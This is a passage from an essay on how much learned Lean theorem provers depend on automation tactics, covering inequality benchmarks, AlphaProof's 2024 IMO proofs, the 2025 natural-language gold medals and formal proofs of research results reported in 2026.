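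1/(ab(a + b + c)) = c/(abc(a + b + c)).

The other two fractions are at most the same expression with a or b as the numerator. The three bounds add up to (a + b + c)/(abc(a + b + c)), which is 1/(abc).

`nlinarith` can prove the lemma by multiplying the hint (a − b)² ≥ 0 by a and by b. The failed script already contained that hint and the two matching ones for the other fractions, and the model uses hints of this kind often. The script failed because it applied them to all the fractions at once instead of treating each fraction separately.

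Another printed example supports the diagnosis less well. In a problem about an unknown function, the prover had to supply a number that is either at most −1 or positive. It chose 0 and called `simp`. Yu and colleagues class this as misuse of automation, but the model itself chose the wrong number.

The formal statement also appears to be false. It reads "a ≤ −1 or a > 0 and …", and Lean groups the "and" first, so a = −1 satisfies it whatever f is. The theorem then implies that every function solves the problem's equation, which is false for the constant function 1. If the prover received the statement as printed, careful reasoning could not have produced a valid proof.

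Goedel-Prover's results by subject further support the criticism. It solved 17.5% of the school algebra problems and none in discrete mathematics, where Lean's arithmetic tactics help little. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its training data, because algebra and applied mathematics made up 68% of a sample of it. But precalculus, number theory and discrete mathematics together made up less than 5% of that sample, and the success rate in undergraduate precalculus was 33.7%. Precalculus exercises consist largely of calculations that tactics do well, which may explain that score better than the training data does.

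### Inequalities made from easy parts

Tactics help most with inequalities, so these should be comparatively easy for learned provers. In 2024 AIPS, a specialised system that learned from inequalities it had generated, solved 10 of 20 olympiad-level problems. Provers that write Lean have since become much stronger, but it is less clear whether they recognise the same inequality in a different form.

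*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests this by systematically altering elementary inequalities. It duplicates the variables, rewrites the algebra, or combines several inequalities into one. A person who can prove the original usually sees how to prove the new version.

For example, a² + b² ≥ 2ab and c² + d² ≥ 2cd are both easy. For positive numbers, a person can multiply them to get

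(a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ 4abcd.

The combination is harder for a single tactic call. One way to write the difference between the two sides is

(a − b)²(c² + d²) + 2ab(c − d)².

The last term comes from multiplying three facts: a > 0, b > 0 and (c − d)² ≥ 0. `nlinarith` multiplies only pairs, so it cannot derive the term this way without ab > 0 as a hint. A prover that splits the problem into its original parts avoids this difficulty, but one that has learned to add more squares to the hint list may not.

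Zhao and colleagues found that all the models did poorly even when the prompt contained formal proofs of the parts. Weak tactics are a poor explanation for this, because the models already had the necessary Lean proofs and only needed to combine them. The result suggests that some of their success on ordinary inequalities comes from recognising which tactic call usually works on similar problems.

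### Definitions from outside the library

A prover may also depend on Mathlib's definitions. Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TAOBENCH*, took 150 exercises from the Lean version of *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. The book builds up much of the subject from scratch, so its Lean version often defines its own objects where Mathlib has equivalents. The researchers translated every exercise into Mathlib's terms, had experts check that the mathematics was the same, and tested provers on both versions:

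| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% |

The four specialised provers scored about 28 percentage points lower on average on Tao's version than on Mathlib's, while GPT-5.1 scored 13 points lower. With eight attempts, GPT-5.1 did slightly better on Tao's version than the best specialised prover did with 128, although it scored lower on Mathlib's. The specialised provers had evidently learned a good deal from training on Mathlib that applies only there.

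Some of that may be knowledge of how to use tactics. `omega` works on Lean's own integers and natural numbers, and `simp` depends on facts marked for it. The prover may have to prove basic facts about a newly defined object before a tactic works on it. A step that takes one tactic call in Mathlib can then require a short proof.

But the models also had to read unfamiliar definitions, and longer prompts alone may have lowered their scores. TaoBench does not separate these causes, though running `grind` alone on both versions would help to do so. If its score fell as sharply as the provers' did, the tactics would be a likely reason for the drop, and if it hardly changed, the likely reason would be the models themselves.

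### How much of a proof is removable

Length is a poor measure of what a model contributed to a proof, even though long proofs look less like the work of a single tactic. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, entered a competition to make existing Lean proofs shorter and faster to check. In their system, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, proposes new versions of a proof. Lean measures each version, and the system keeps it only if it improves the competition score. Each problem could cost at most $3.

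The entry covered 60 proofs, ten of them from PutnamBench. Those ten shrank by about 97%, from 27,324 tokens (units of Lean code, such as names or symbols) to 874. AI provers probably wrote the originals, since PutnamBench's creators publish no proofs of their own.

The model shortened one of the ten proofs from 294 lines and 1,754 tokens to 27 tokens. The problem, from the 1964 contest, is about a collection of subsets of an n-element set. Any two subsets in the collection overlap, and no other subset overlaps with all of them. The task is to show that the collection contains exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets. The new proof uses an existing Mathlib theorem that is essentially the same result. It rewrites the problem to match the theorem and finishes with `grind`.

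Most of the original proof was therefore unnecessary, but deleting lines would not have revealed this. Rao and colleagues also built a program without a learned model that removes idle steps, trims lists of facts and tries to replace the end of a proof with one tactic call. On 15 practice problems, its gain in the competition score corresponds to an average cut of about 16% in length and checking effort, compared with about 88% for the full system. This kind of cleanup accounts for only a small part of the savings, and the rest came from finding a different proof.

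The shorter proof of the 1964 problem relies more on the library and on automation than the long one did. This counts against the view that provers depend too heavily on tactics, because the long proof's weakness was doing by hand what Lean could already do. Seed-Prover's proof of the first IMO problem, which Bakšys and colleagues print beside Dafny's empty proof, also does steps by hand. It writes out both steps of Euclid's algorithm, has `ring` check them, and then specifies each rewrite of the greatest common divisor separately.

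In the failed inequality proof in *FormalMATH*, the prover made the opposite mistake and gave the tactic a goal that was far too big for it. In both cases the prover misjudged what the automation could do, and better judgement would have fixed the proof. A reward based only on whether Lean accepts the proof does little to correct this, because a clumsy proof still gets the full reward, and when a proof fails, the reward doesn't show which step was too large.

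It would probably not fix the failures in *Ineq-Comp*, where the models were given working proofs of the parts and still could not combine them. Those failures are the best reason in these experiments to suspect that the models depend on familiar patterns, and are not just using good tools carelessly.

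## AlphaProof and formal proofs of new IMO problems

A newly set IMO problem is a stricter test than any problem in miniF2F or PutnamBench, because a prover's training data cannot contain a solution to it. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried its system AlphaProof on that year's IMO, and it proved three of the six problems in Lean, including the hardest.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model combined with AlphaZero, the learning method the company had used to master chess, shogi and Go. For each position in a game, AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search explores those moves several steps ahead, focusing on the lines that look best. The results then train the network to suggest better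 moves.

*IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) is a discussion of the project on the Lean chat server, where Jason Rute later summarised a talk by David Silver, one of the project's leaders. In AlphaProof, a position is a proof state and a move is a tactic call. The model therefore chooses a tactic and its arguments, as OpenAI's 2022 prover did, and a single move can trigger a full run of `nlinarith`.

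AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and Rute reported that the model formalised each one in many ways. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can still learn from a false one.

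Stanislas Polu, first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper, doubted that the tree search mattered. He had tried hard to make such searches beat plain expert iteration and had never convinced himself that they did. Rute answered that AlphaZero's method is also a way of learning, and that in Meta AI's earlier prover a similar method had learned much faster than expert iteration.

AlphaProof also keeps learning during the contest. It generates variations of the current problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on its successes until it can solve the original. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay written before the 2025 contest, these updates apply only to that problem, so each problem gets its own slightly different prover.

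### The 2024 contest

Experts translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems (1 and 6) and one number theory problem (2). AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems (3 and 5).

Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems completely and earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard congratulated the team in Wieser's thread, but asked whether one could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem, since the students would also have solved more with that much time.

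Heather Macbeth asked whether the formal statements had included the answers, as miniF2F's do. Floris van Doorn guessed that the team had instead left a blank for the answer, and Wieser confirmed it. A prover could fill such a blank by restating the question ("the set of all pairs with this property"), which would make the theorem true but useless. Gemini generated many candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them.

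Knowing the answer to a problem sometimes does little to help prove it, as Problem 1 shows. It asks for which real numbers α the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. To rule out all other numbers, Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, first shifts α by an even integer so that it lies between −1 and 1. If α is positive, let m be the smallest integer with mα ≥ 1. The first m − 1 terms are then 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of m. Arithmetic tactics can check those terms once m is given, but they will not supply the idea of using m.

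For negative α, the July 2024 version of the notes takes the smallest m with mα ≤ −1 and mistakenly gives the sum as −(m − 1). With α = −1/2 and m = 2, the sum is −2, which is a multiple of 2. Requiring mα < −1 repairs the argument, since the sum is then −(m + 1). Lean would have rejected the original step, though a human reader would probably forgive the slip.

### Problem 2, step by step

The second problem asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a has the same value for all sufficiently large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1.

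The decisive idea is to study divisibility by ab + 1. For a = 2 and b = 3, this number is 7. When n = 5, the two expressions are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. When n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. This pattern repeats every six steps, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

In general, write m for ab + 1. Since m leaves remainder 1 on division by a or b, it shares no factor with either. Euler's theorem then gives a number φ(m) such that a and b, raised to any multiple of φ(m), leave remainder 1 on division by m. Choose a large n for which n + 1 is such a multiple. Writing ≡ for "leaves the same remainder on division by m",

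a·(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab ≡ 1 + ab ≡ 0.

The number m shares no factor with a, so it divides aⁿ + b. It divides bⁿ + a for the same reason, and therefore divides g.

For the next exponent, aⁿ⁺¹ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b when divided by m. Since g divides aⁿ⁺¹ + b, m divides b + 1. By symmetry, m also divides a + 1. Hence ab + 1 is at most b + 1 and at most a + 1, which forces a = b = 1.

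IMOSLLean4's *IMO 2024 N4 (P2)* is a Lean proof that follows a solution by a human contributor to the AoPS forum. It uses just these two exponents, and its author knows of no solution that avoids ab + 1. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2*, by Joseph Myers, also uses ab + 1.

AlphaProof's proof has the same mathematical core. *AlphaProof and the IMO* compares it to the neatest official solution, but with the order reversed. AlphaProof first proves that if ab + 1 divides g, then a = b = 1, and only afterwards proves that ab + 1 does divide g. Lean's keyword for this is `suffices`, which introduces a statement that would be enough to finish the proof. Readers often noticed it in AlphaProof's proofs.

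Kevin Lacker suggested in Wieser's thread that the scripts keep the order in which the search found the steps. That would make sense here, because a prover that guesses "it suffices that ab + 1 divides g" can quickly check whether the guess would be useful before trying to prove it. The script does not record how many other guesses the search tried.

This table sorts the steps of the argument by what a prover has to bring to them:

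| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The answer is (1, 1) | a candidate answer, easy to guess from small cases |
| Look at ab + 1 | an invented expression |
| a and b share no factor with ab + 1 | routine library facts |
| Choose n so that n + 1 is a multiple of φ(ab + 1) | a witness, and the decision to use Euler's theorem |
| ab + 1 divides g | algebra and a fact about cancelling factors |
| Use the next exponent as well | another witness |
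| ab + 1 divides a + 1 and b + 1 | substitution |
| a = b = 1 | a small inequality |

The last line is the natural place for `nlinarith`. Suppose ab ≤ b, b ≥ 1 and, for contradiction, a ≥ 2. Then

(b − ab) + (a − 2)(b − 1) + (a − 2) + (b − 1) = −1,

although none of the four terms on the left can be negative. The tactic needs only one product of two comparisons, so it can find this certificate without a hint. `omega` cannot, because it treats ab as unrelated to a and b. `simp` is useful for facts about common factors and remainders.

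None of the three tactics could have started the proof. `nlinarith` does not handle divisibility, `omega` handles remainders only when the divisor is a fixed number, and `simp` rewrites what is already in the goal, which contains neither ab + 1 nor φ. Automation could do much of the work here, but only after the prover had supplied an expression, a theorem and two exponents, whereas the 1964 inequality needed only three obvious squares.

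Still, ab + 1 is a short expression. It is one of only 40 that combine 1, a, b and ab with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, if an expression and its negative count as one. A program could list all 40 and discard most by testing small numbers. It would be harder for a programmer to know beforehand to look for a divisor, and then to combine it with Euler's theorem and the right exponents.

Simpler versions of the problem also suggest using ab + 1. When b = 1, the greatest common divisor is a + 1 for every odd n and at most 2 for every even n, so a must be 1. In this case, a + 1 equals ab + 1. AlphaProof's training on variations could in principle benefit from special cases like this one.

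*AlphaProof and the IMO* tested how much the key idea helps a general-purpose model. In about a dozen tries, OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to solve the problem even in ordinary language. With a hint to work modulo ab + 1 and look for an exponent that suits Euler's theorem, o4-mini-high produced a valid proof, while Gemini seemed to ignore the hint. But the hint contained most of the invented steps in the table, so o4-mini-high's success is weak evidence that it could have found them itself.

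### Pointless steps and clever tactic calls

The published script for problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, which it writes as `(10) + 2`. Because the theorem doesn't mention 12, the base case and the inductive step both require proving the theorem itself. AlphaProof carries out the entire proof in the base case. It then proves the inductive step from the induction hypothesis, using the odd call `congr 26` where `assumption` would do.

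Van Doorn called the proofs "incredibly ugly" and was amazed that a system taking such steps had still found a solution. Lacker compared them with the aimless moves that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, made once it was winning. Wasted steps don't make a proof invalid. Myers suggested, more charitably, that the idle steps might give the model extra computation before a difficult choice, as filler words do for some language models, but nobody in the thread tested this idea.

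Kim Morrison took the strange syntax of AlphaProof's proofs as a sign that the system had learned mainly through trial and error in Lean, with little imitation of human proofs. If so, AlphaProof probably adapted to Lean's tactics much as OpenAI's prover had.

Other readers admired how AlphaProof used that automation. Jireh Loreaux pointed to `nlinarith` calls whose hints were themselves small lemmas, some proved on the spot by `norm_cast`, a tactic that moves facts between number systems. Such hints take more work to assemble than the square of a difference. Google DeepMind's Lean experts added the explanatory comments in the published proofs, so the comments are not evidence of the model's understanding.

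The 2025 rewrite of `field_simp` appears to have broken at least one of AlphaProof's proofs. A reader reported the failure in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, which Wieser (2025) opened when Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature*.

### Problem 6: a long case analysis

Only five contestants fully solved problem 6. It concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

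f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2.

A prover must find a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values and show that no function gives three. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x works. If the fractional part of x is at least that of y, the first equation holds, and otherwise the second does. The sum f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 for all other r. None of the arithmetic tactics would propose a formula like this, which is called a witness. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the solutions with Myers, was impressed that the program could find a "non-obvious construction".

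For the other half, a contestant would usually prove general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. *AlphaProof and the IMO* found no such facts in AlphaProof's proof. The proof repeatedly applies the given condition to particular numbers, splits into cases each time, and eventually rules them all out. The essay calls this about as low a road as a solution could take, and doubts that a system limited to problems of this kind is doing interesting mathematics.

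That complaint is fair about insight, but the tedious half still requires the prover to make many choices. Each use of the condition needs values for x and y, and a bad choice only adds cases, while a good one can remove the split, as when setting y = x turns both equations into f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). Once the values are fixed, the equations are linear in the values of f, so a tactic such as `linarith` can treat each value as an unknown and check whether a case is contradictory. This division between choosing values and checking cases suits a tree search with strong arithmetic tactics well, and may partly explain why AlphaProof solved a problem that almost all the contestants failed to solve.

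### IMO proofs in small pieces

Models without AlphaProof's training had trouble even with small parts of IMO proofs. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov, 2024) contains Lean proofs of the 14 IMO problems in miniF2F's test set that had no public Lean proof, and of three IMO problems from 2022 and 2023. It also divides the proofs of 13 IMO problems into 1,329 lemmas.

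Some of these are close to what a tactic can prove alone. One example is that p/(p − 1) ≤ 4/3 for every whole number p above 4, which reduces to p ≥ 4 when the denominators are cleared. Others need a short argument. For example, if p is a prime, p ≤ b and aᵖ = b! + p, then p divides a. Since p ≤ b, p is a factor of b!, so it divides b! + p, which equals aᵖ. A prime that divides a power of a also divides a.

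In a later version of the paper, the team gave the lemmas to o3-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025:

| o3-mini's proofs | Correct |
|---|---|
| In ordinary language | 75.5% |
| In Lean, first attempt | 6.0% |
| In Lean, after 5 rounds of error messages | 18.4% |
| In Lean, after 10 rounds | 23.8% |

The gap was widest on a problem from 1965, where o3-mini correctly explained 97.3% of the lemmas but proved 16.4% in Lean. Its Lean proofs nearly always followed the same approach as its explanations, so it mostly lacked skill in Lean. Its errors included calls to library facts and tactics that did not exist.

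So o3-mini often had the idea but could not get Lean's tools to carry it out. The 2022 critic described the opposite, with the tools doing the mathematics and the model merely calling them. One problem from 1985 supplies 427 of the lemmas and heavily affects the overall percentages, but the gap between explaining and proving appears in all 13 problems.

Yousefzadeh and colleagues' own proof of the 1964 triangle inequality takes 50 lines, where OpenAI's model needed one.

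### The request for number theory or combinatorics

Meta AI's ten IMO problems only partly met the LessWrong commenter's request for a proof in combinatorics or number theory. Yousefzadeh and colleagues object that those problems either dated from the 1960s or had simplified or faulty statements. They found similar flaws in the proofs showcased for a later system. One relied on an error in the formal statement, and another showed only that a solution exists, although the contest asked for a proof that there are infinitely many.

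AlphaProof's proof of problem 2 avoids both defects. The number theory problem was new, its statement left the answer open, and the argument needed an expression that the tactics would not have supplied. The proof is therefore convincing by the commenter's own standard. The commenter asked for number theory or combinatorics, so the standard is met without a combinatorics proof, though the lack of one limits how far we can generalise from this result.

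Problem 5, which AlphaProof did not solve, shows why combinatorics was harder. A snail has to cross a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers where the monster was. Solvers must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three.

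The main case can be proved in a few lines of ordinary language. The snail walks along the second row until it finds the monster. If that monster is not in an edge column, the snail then passes it on the left, steps down to the third row and returns to the monster's column, which is safe from there on. If another monster blocks the left detour in the third row, the right detour must be free, because each row has only one monster. If the first monster is in an edge column, a staircase-shaped path works similarly.

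`nlinarith` is of almost no use on the snail problem. A formal proof has to define paths, what the snail knows, and a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing the next path from that knowledge. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, Google DeepMind's team needed more than a day just to state the problem in Lean. Wieser noted in his thread that simulating games by computer can suggest a strategy but proves that it works only if the simulations cover every possible opponent, and this grid has far too many monster arrangements for that.

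The other missed problem concerns a sequence in which each new term counts how often the previous one has appeared. The team ran AlphaProof for an extra day, hoping for one point of partial credit, but did not get it. Both missed problems could be proved in Lean, since Myers finished formal proofs of them by December 2024, each longer than any IMO proof then in Mathlib's archive. In May 2025, *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (Opt, 2025) reported that a system built on OpenAI's general-purpose models had solved one of the two, but Wieser could not tell whether its developers were claiming a Lean proof.

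### The contests of 2025 and 2026

Two other systems did better at the 2025 IMO. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each proved five of the six problems formally, enough for a gold-medal score, although Seed-Prover completed its fifth only after the contest. Both systems used a specialised solver for the geometry problem. The problem they missed was again in combinatorics, about covering a grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level that year, with proofs in ordinary language.

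But one of the five, Problem 1 of 2025, was also combinatorial. In it, n lines have to cover a triangular array of points with n on each side. A line is sunny if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3.

A standard solution counts the 3n − 3 points on the triangle's edge. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge in at most two points. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge points, so 3n − 3 ≤ 2n and n ≤ 3. For larger n, some line must therefore run along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which one can check by hand.

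`omega` can conclude n ≤ 3 directly from the inequality, but the prover has to supply the idea of counting edge points and the formal versions of facts that a person sees in the picture. With this problem, provers had also met the combinatorics half of the 2022 request.

The formal results on the 2026 contest include the geometry problem that MechGeo proved in Lean. Problem 5 of that year, as Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, records it, involves inequalities of the kind that dominated the original dispute. It asks for all functions f from the positive numbers to the positive numbers with

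√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y))

for all x and y. The functions f(x) = x + c with c ≥ 0 all work, by the standard inequalities between means. After someone squares away the roots, `nlinarith` needs only the square of x − y − c as a hint.

The proof that there are no others begins by substituting x = f(y). This makes both the left and right sides equal to f(y), so the middle must also equal f(y), which gives f(f(y)) = 2f(y) − y. `linarith` can derive this equation, but it does not supply the substitution. The rest of the proof must show that f(y) − y is the same for every y. One way is to apply f repeatedly to two different starting numbers and compare the resulting sequences far from zero. There is no obvious single tactic call for that part.

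## Proofs found in ordinary language first

AlphaProof and the other provers could all use a proof assistant or a geometry engine, so some of the mathematics in their solutions may have come from those tools. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced IMO proofs that their models had written in ordinary language, without tactics.

### The gold medals of July 2025

OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model that its researchers had not designed specifically for mathematics. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, without internet access or mathematical software. Some of its proofs were five to ten pages long. Three former IMO medallists graded them and gave the model full marks on problems 1 to 5. Its score of 35 out of 42 was the lowest that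 earned a gold medal, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

Google DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini model that explores several lines of argument in parallel. The model solved the same five problems, and the IMO's own coordinators graded its proofs. The company described the approach as "based purely on natural language" in a statement that Lean users discussed in a chat thread (Asher (2025), in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*).

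Both models missed problem 6, which was about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. OpenAI's model offered no answer, and Alex Wei, one of its developers, saw this as progress because the model had recognised that it had not found a solution. Seed-Prover and Aristotle, which wrote their proofs in Lean, also missed it. On this exam, tactics did not help the formal systems solve anything that the other models could not. This is limited evidence, because there were only six problems and the systems were very different.

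Several people in Asher's thread objected to how OpenAI had reported its result. One quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who declined to comment on self-reported contest scores if the method had not been disclosed in advance. Another asked how much computing power OpenAI had used and what it had taught the model. Those details matter a great deal for comparing the model with students but less here, because a proof that took a thousand parallel attempts would still have been written without help from `nlinarith`.

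A more serious complication is that Lean may have played a part in Gemini's training. A contributor called Opt noticed that Google DeepMind had thanked members of the AlphaProof team, and wondered whether Lean had helped train a program that checks prose proofs. If it did, Lean's tactics may have influenced what Gemini learned, but Gemini still had to find its arguments during the contest without using those tactics.

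These results show that a learned model can produce olympiad arguments unaided, but not how earlier formal systems reached their scores. OpenAI's 2022 prover was a small model that could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, and what a far stronger model did three years later is no guide to what it could have done without `nlinarith`. The results are better evidence about Seed-Prover and Aristotle, because those systems date from the same summer, but even there they make it only plausible that the models supplied most of the ideas.

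### A forecast from the 2022 dispute

The LessWrong thread in which a commenter credited the tactics also contains a forecast of an AI gold medal. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had earlier put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. In the thread, he reported raising this to less than 8%, mainly because he had noticed how often four solved problems were enough for a gold, and how often those could be the easier ones.

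A gold in 2025 required the equivalent of five complete solutions, so 2025 was not one of those years. Like Christiano, Wei expected slower progress, predicting in 2021 that AI would solve 30% of MATH by July 2025. MATH is the collection of exercises that supplied more than half of miniF2F.

An event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. The gold medals don't refute the commenter's criticism either, because the 1964 proof did rely mostly on `nlinarith`. But that was one proof by one model, and it turned out to be a poor guide to how soon models would manage without tactics.

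### Research proofs in 2026

Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions that use school mathematics. Research problems may not have such solutions, so they are a harder test of whether a model can supply ideas.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy and chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct. The company had also believed its proof of problem 2 until outside mathematicians persuaded it otherwise. Experts have to read a long prose proof closely and can still be wrong about it, as happened with problem 2, which is a good reason to put a proof into Lean after finding it.

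Some mathematicians already worked out proofs in ordinary language before formalizing them. In September, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on fluid equations with Lean-verified proofs, but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed the same sequence. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991, roughly, that a wave can focus extremely sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. The model's proof covers every dimension, and the key to it is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day.

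That equation does not appear in the conjecture, so the prover had to invent it, as with a witness or an intermediate lemma. None of the tactics used in olympiad proofs search for differential equations. This is a better reason than the dates for crediting the model with the idea, because the model could have tested parts of its argument in Lean before 18 October. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, reports that many systems now call Lean while they work. Lean could have shown that a step was wrong, but it would not have supplied the equation.

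He gives another example from May 2026, when GPT-5.4 found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The model applied methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not normally use. A hammer can select library facts that resemble the goal, but it is a much larger step to recognise that a different branch of mathematics is useful.

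### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 open problems for which the model reported a full or partial solution, out of about 4,000 it tried.

Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's formal mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The rest, more than half, were written only in prose, so they have no formal proof in which a tactic could have supplied the steps.

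The existing code is not always complete. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the Xena post about 290 theorems released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. The writer had the impression that OpenAI had published before some of the formalisations were finished. If so, those proofs were also written in ordinary language first.

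The manuscripts are weaker evidence about how the model found its ideas. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. For the rest, outsiders can see the finished argument but not whether the model used Lean, a computer algebra system or any other tool.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines and in 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has two formal proofs of very different lengths. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

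On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both and found that they prove the same five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it:

| Version | Lines of Lean | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | 175,187 |
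| Rewritten, readable edition | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Rewritten, compact edition | about 76,000 | 792 |

The figures for the rewritten editions leave out comments and blank lines. With those included, the compact edition has about 113,000 lines and is still roughly 150 times shorter than the original.

Line counts are a poor measure of the work behind a proof. The first version has 150 times as many lines as a rewritten edition that proves the same theorems. The same team released two rewritten editions together, one for readers and one for brevity, and their line counts differ by a factor of four.

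The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib (Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). The proof would have been far shorter if Mathlib had contained those theories, but that would not have changed who thought of the argument.

Missing background explains only part of the difference. If the 6.6% applies to lines, the final argument alone takes up more than a million, about ten times the length of the entire compact edition. Jay reports that volunteers used automatic tools to look for parts of the original that the final theorems did not depend on, and could remove only about 8%. The trimmed version never compiled. Almost all of those 17 million lines had a purpose in the original proof, but most were unnecessary once someone wrote the proof differently.

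A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a contrasting case that supports the same point. According to He, in September 2026 Claude completed in eleven days a formalisation that a team led by Kevin Buzzard had expected to take years. At about 14 million lines, the proof is nearly as long as the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it needed no new central idea because mathematicians had known how to prove the theorem since the 1990s.

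*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood deductions from it. The estimate bounds certain sums over prime numbers. Its proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For sums up to x, the chain has about √x links. Alpöge contributed the plan to combine two earlier ideas, and he credits Claude with the length of the chain, so the question of credit here is mainly between a person and a model.

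This case also reversed the usual order of publication. Alpöge released only the Lean proof, because the prose version that Claude had produced was more than 250,000 pages long and unreadable. Mathematicians then had to work back from the code to an explanation. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it had only reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

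### Which tactics the long proofs use

The certification does not show how much the tactics contributed. Before the independent checkers ran, the Lean community exported the raw proof, which is what remains after every tactic has finished. It records a step that `nlinarith` found and a step that Claude spelled out in full the same way, as logical steps.

The source files preserve the tactic calls. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original version, charts the tactics and shows which files use each one. There seems to be no similar breakdown for the rewritten version or for OpenAI's October proofs. Such a count would also be of limited use, because it would not show what Claude would have done if a tactic had been missing.

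Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short version took one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. The time fell by a much smaller factor than the number of lines. This may be a faint sign that each line of the short version takes more computation, as heavier tactic calls would, but the difference in hardware could also explain it.

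### When automation fills in a known argument

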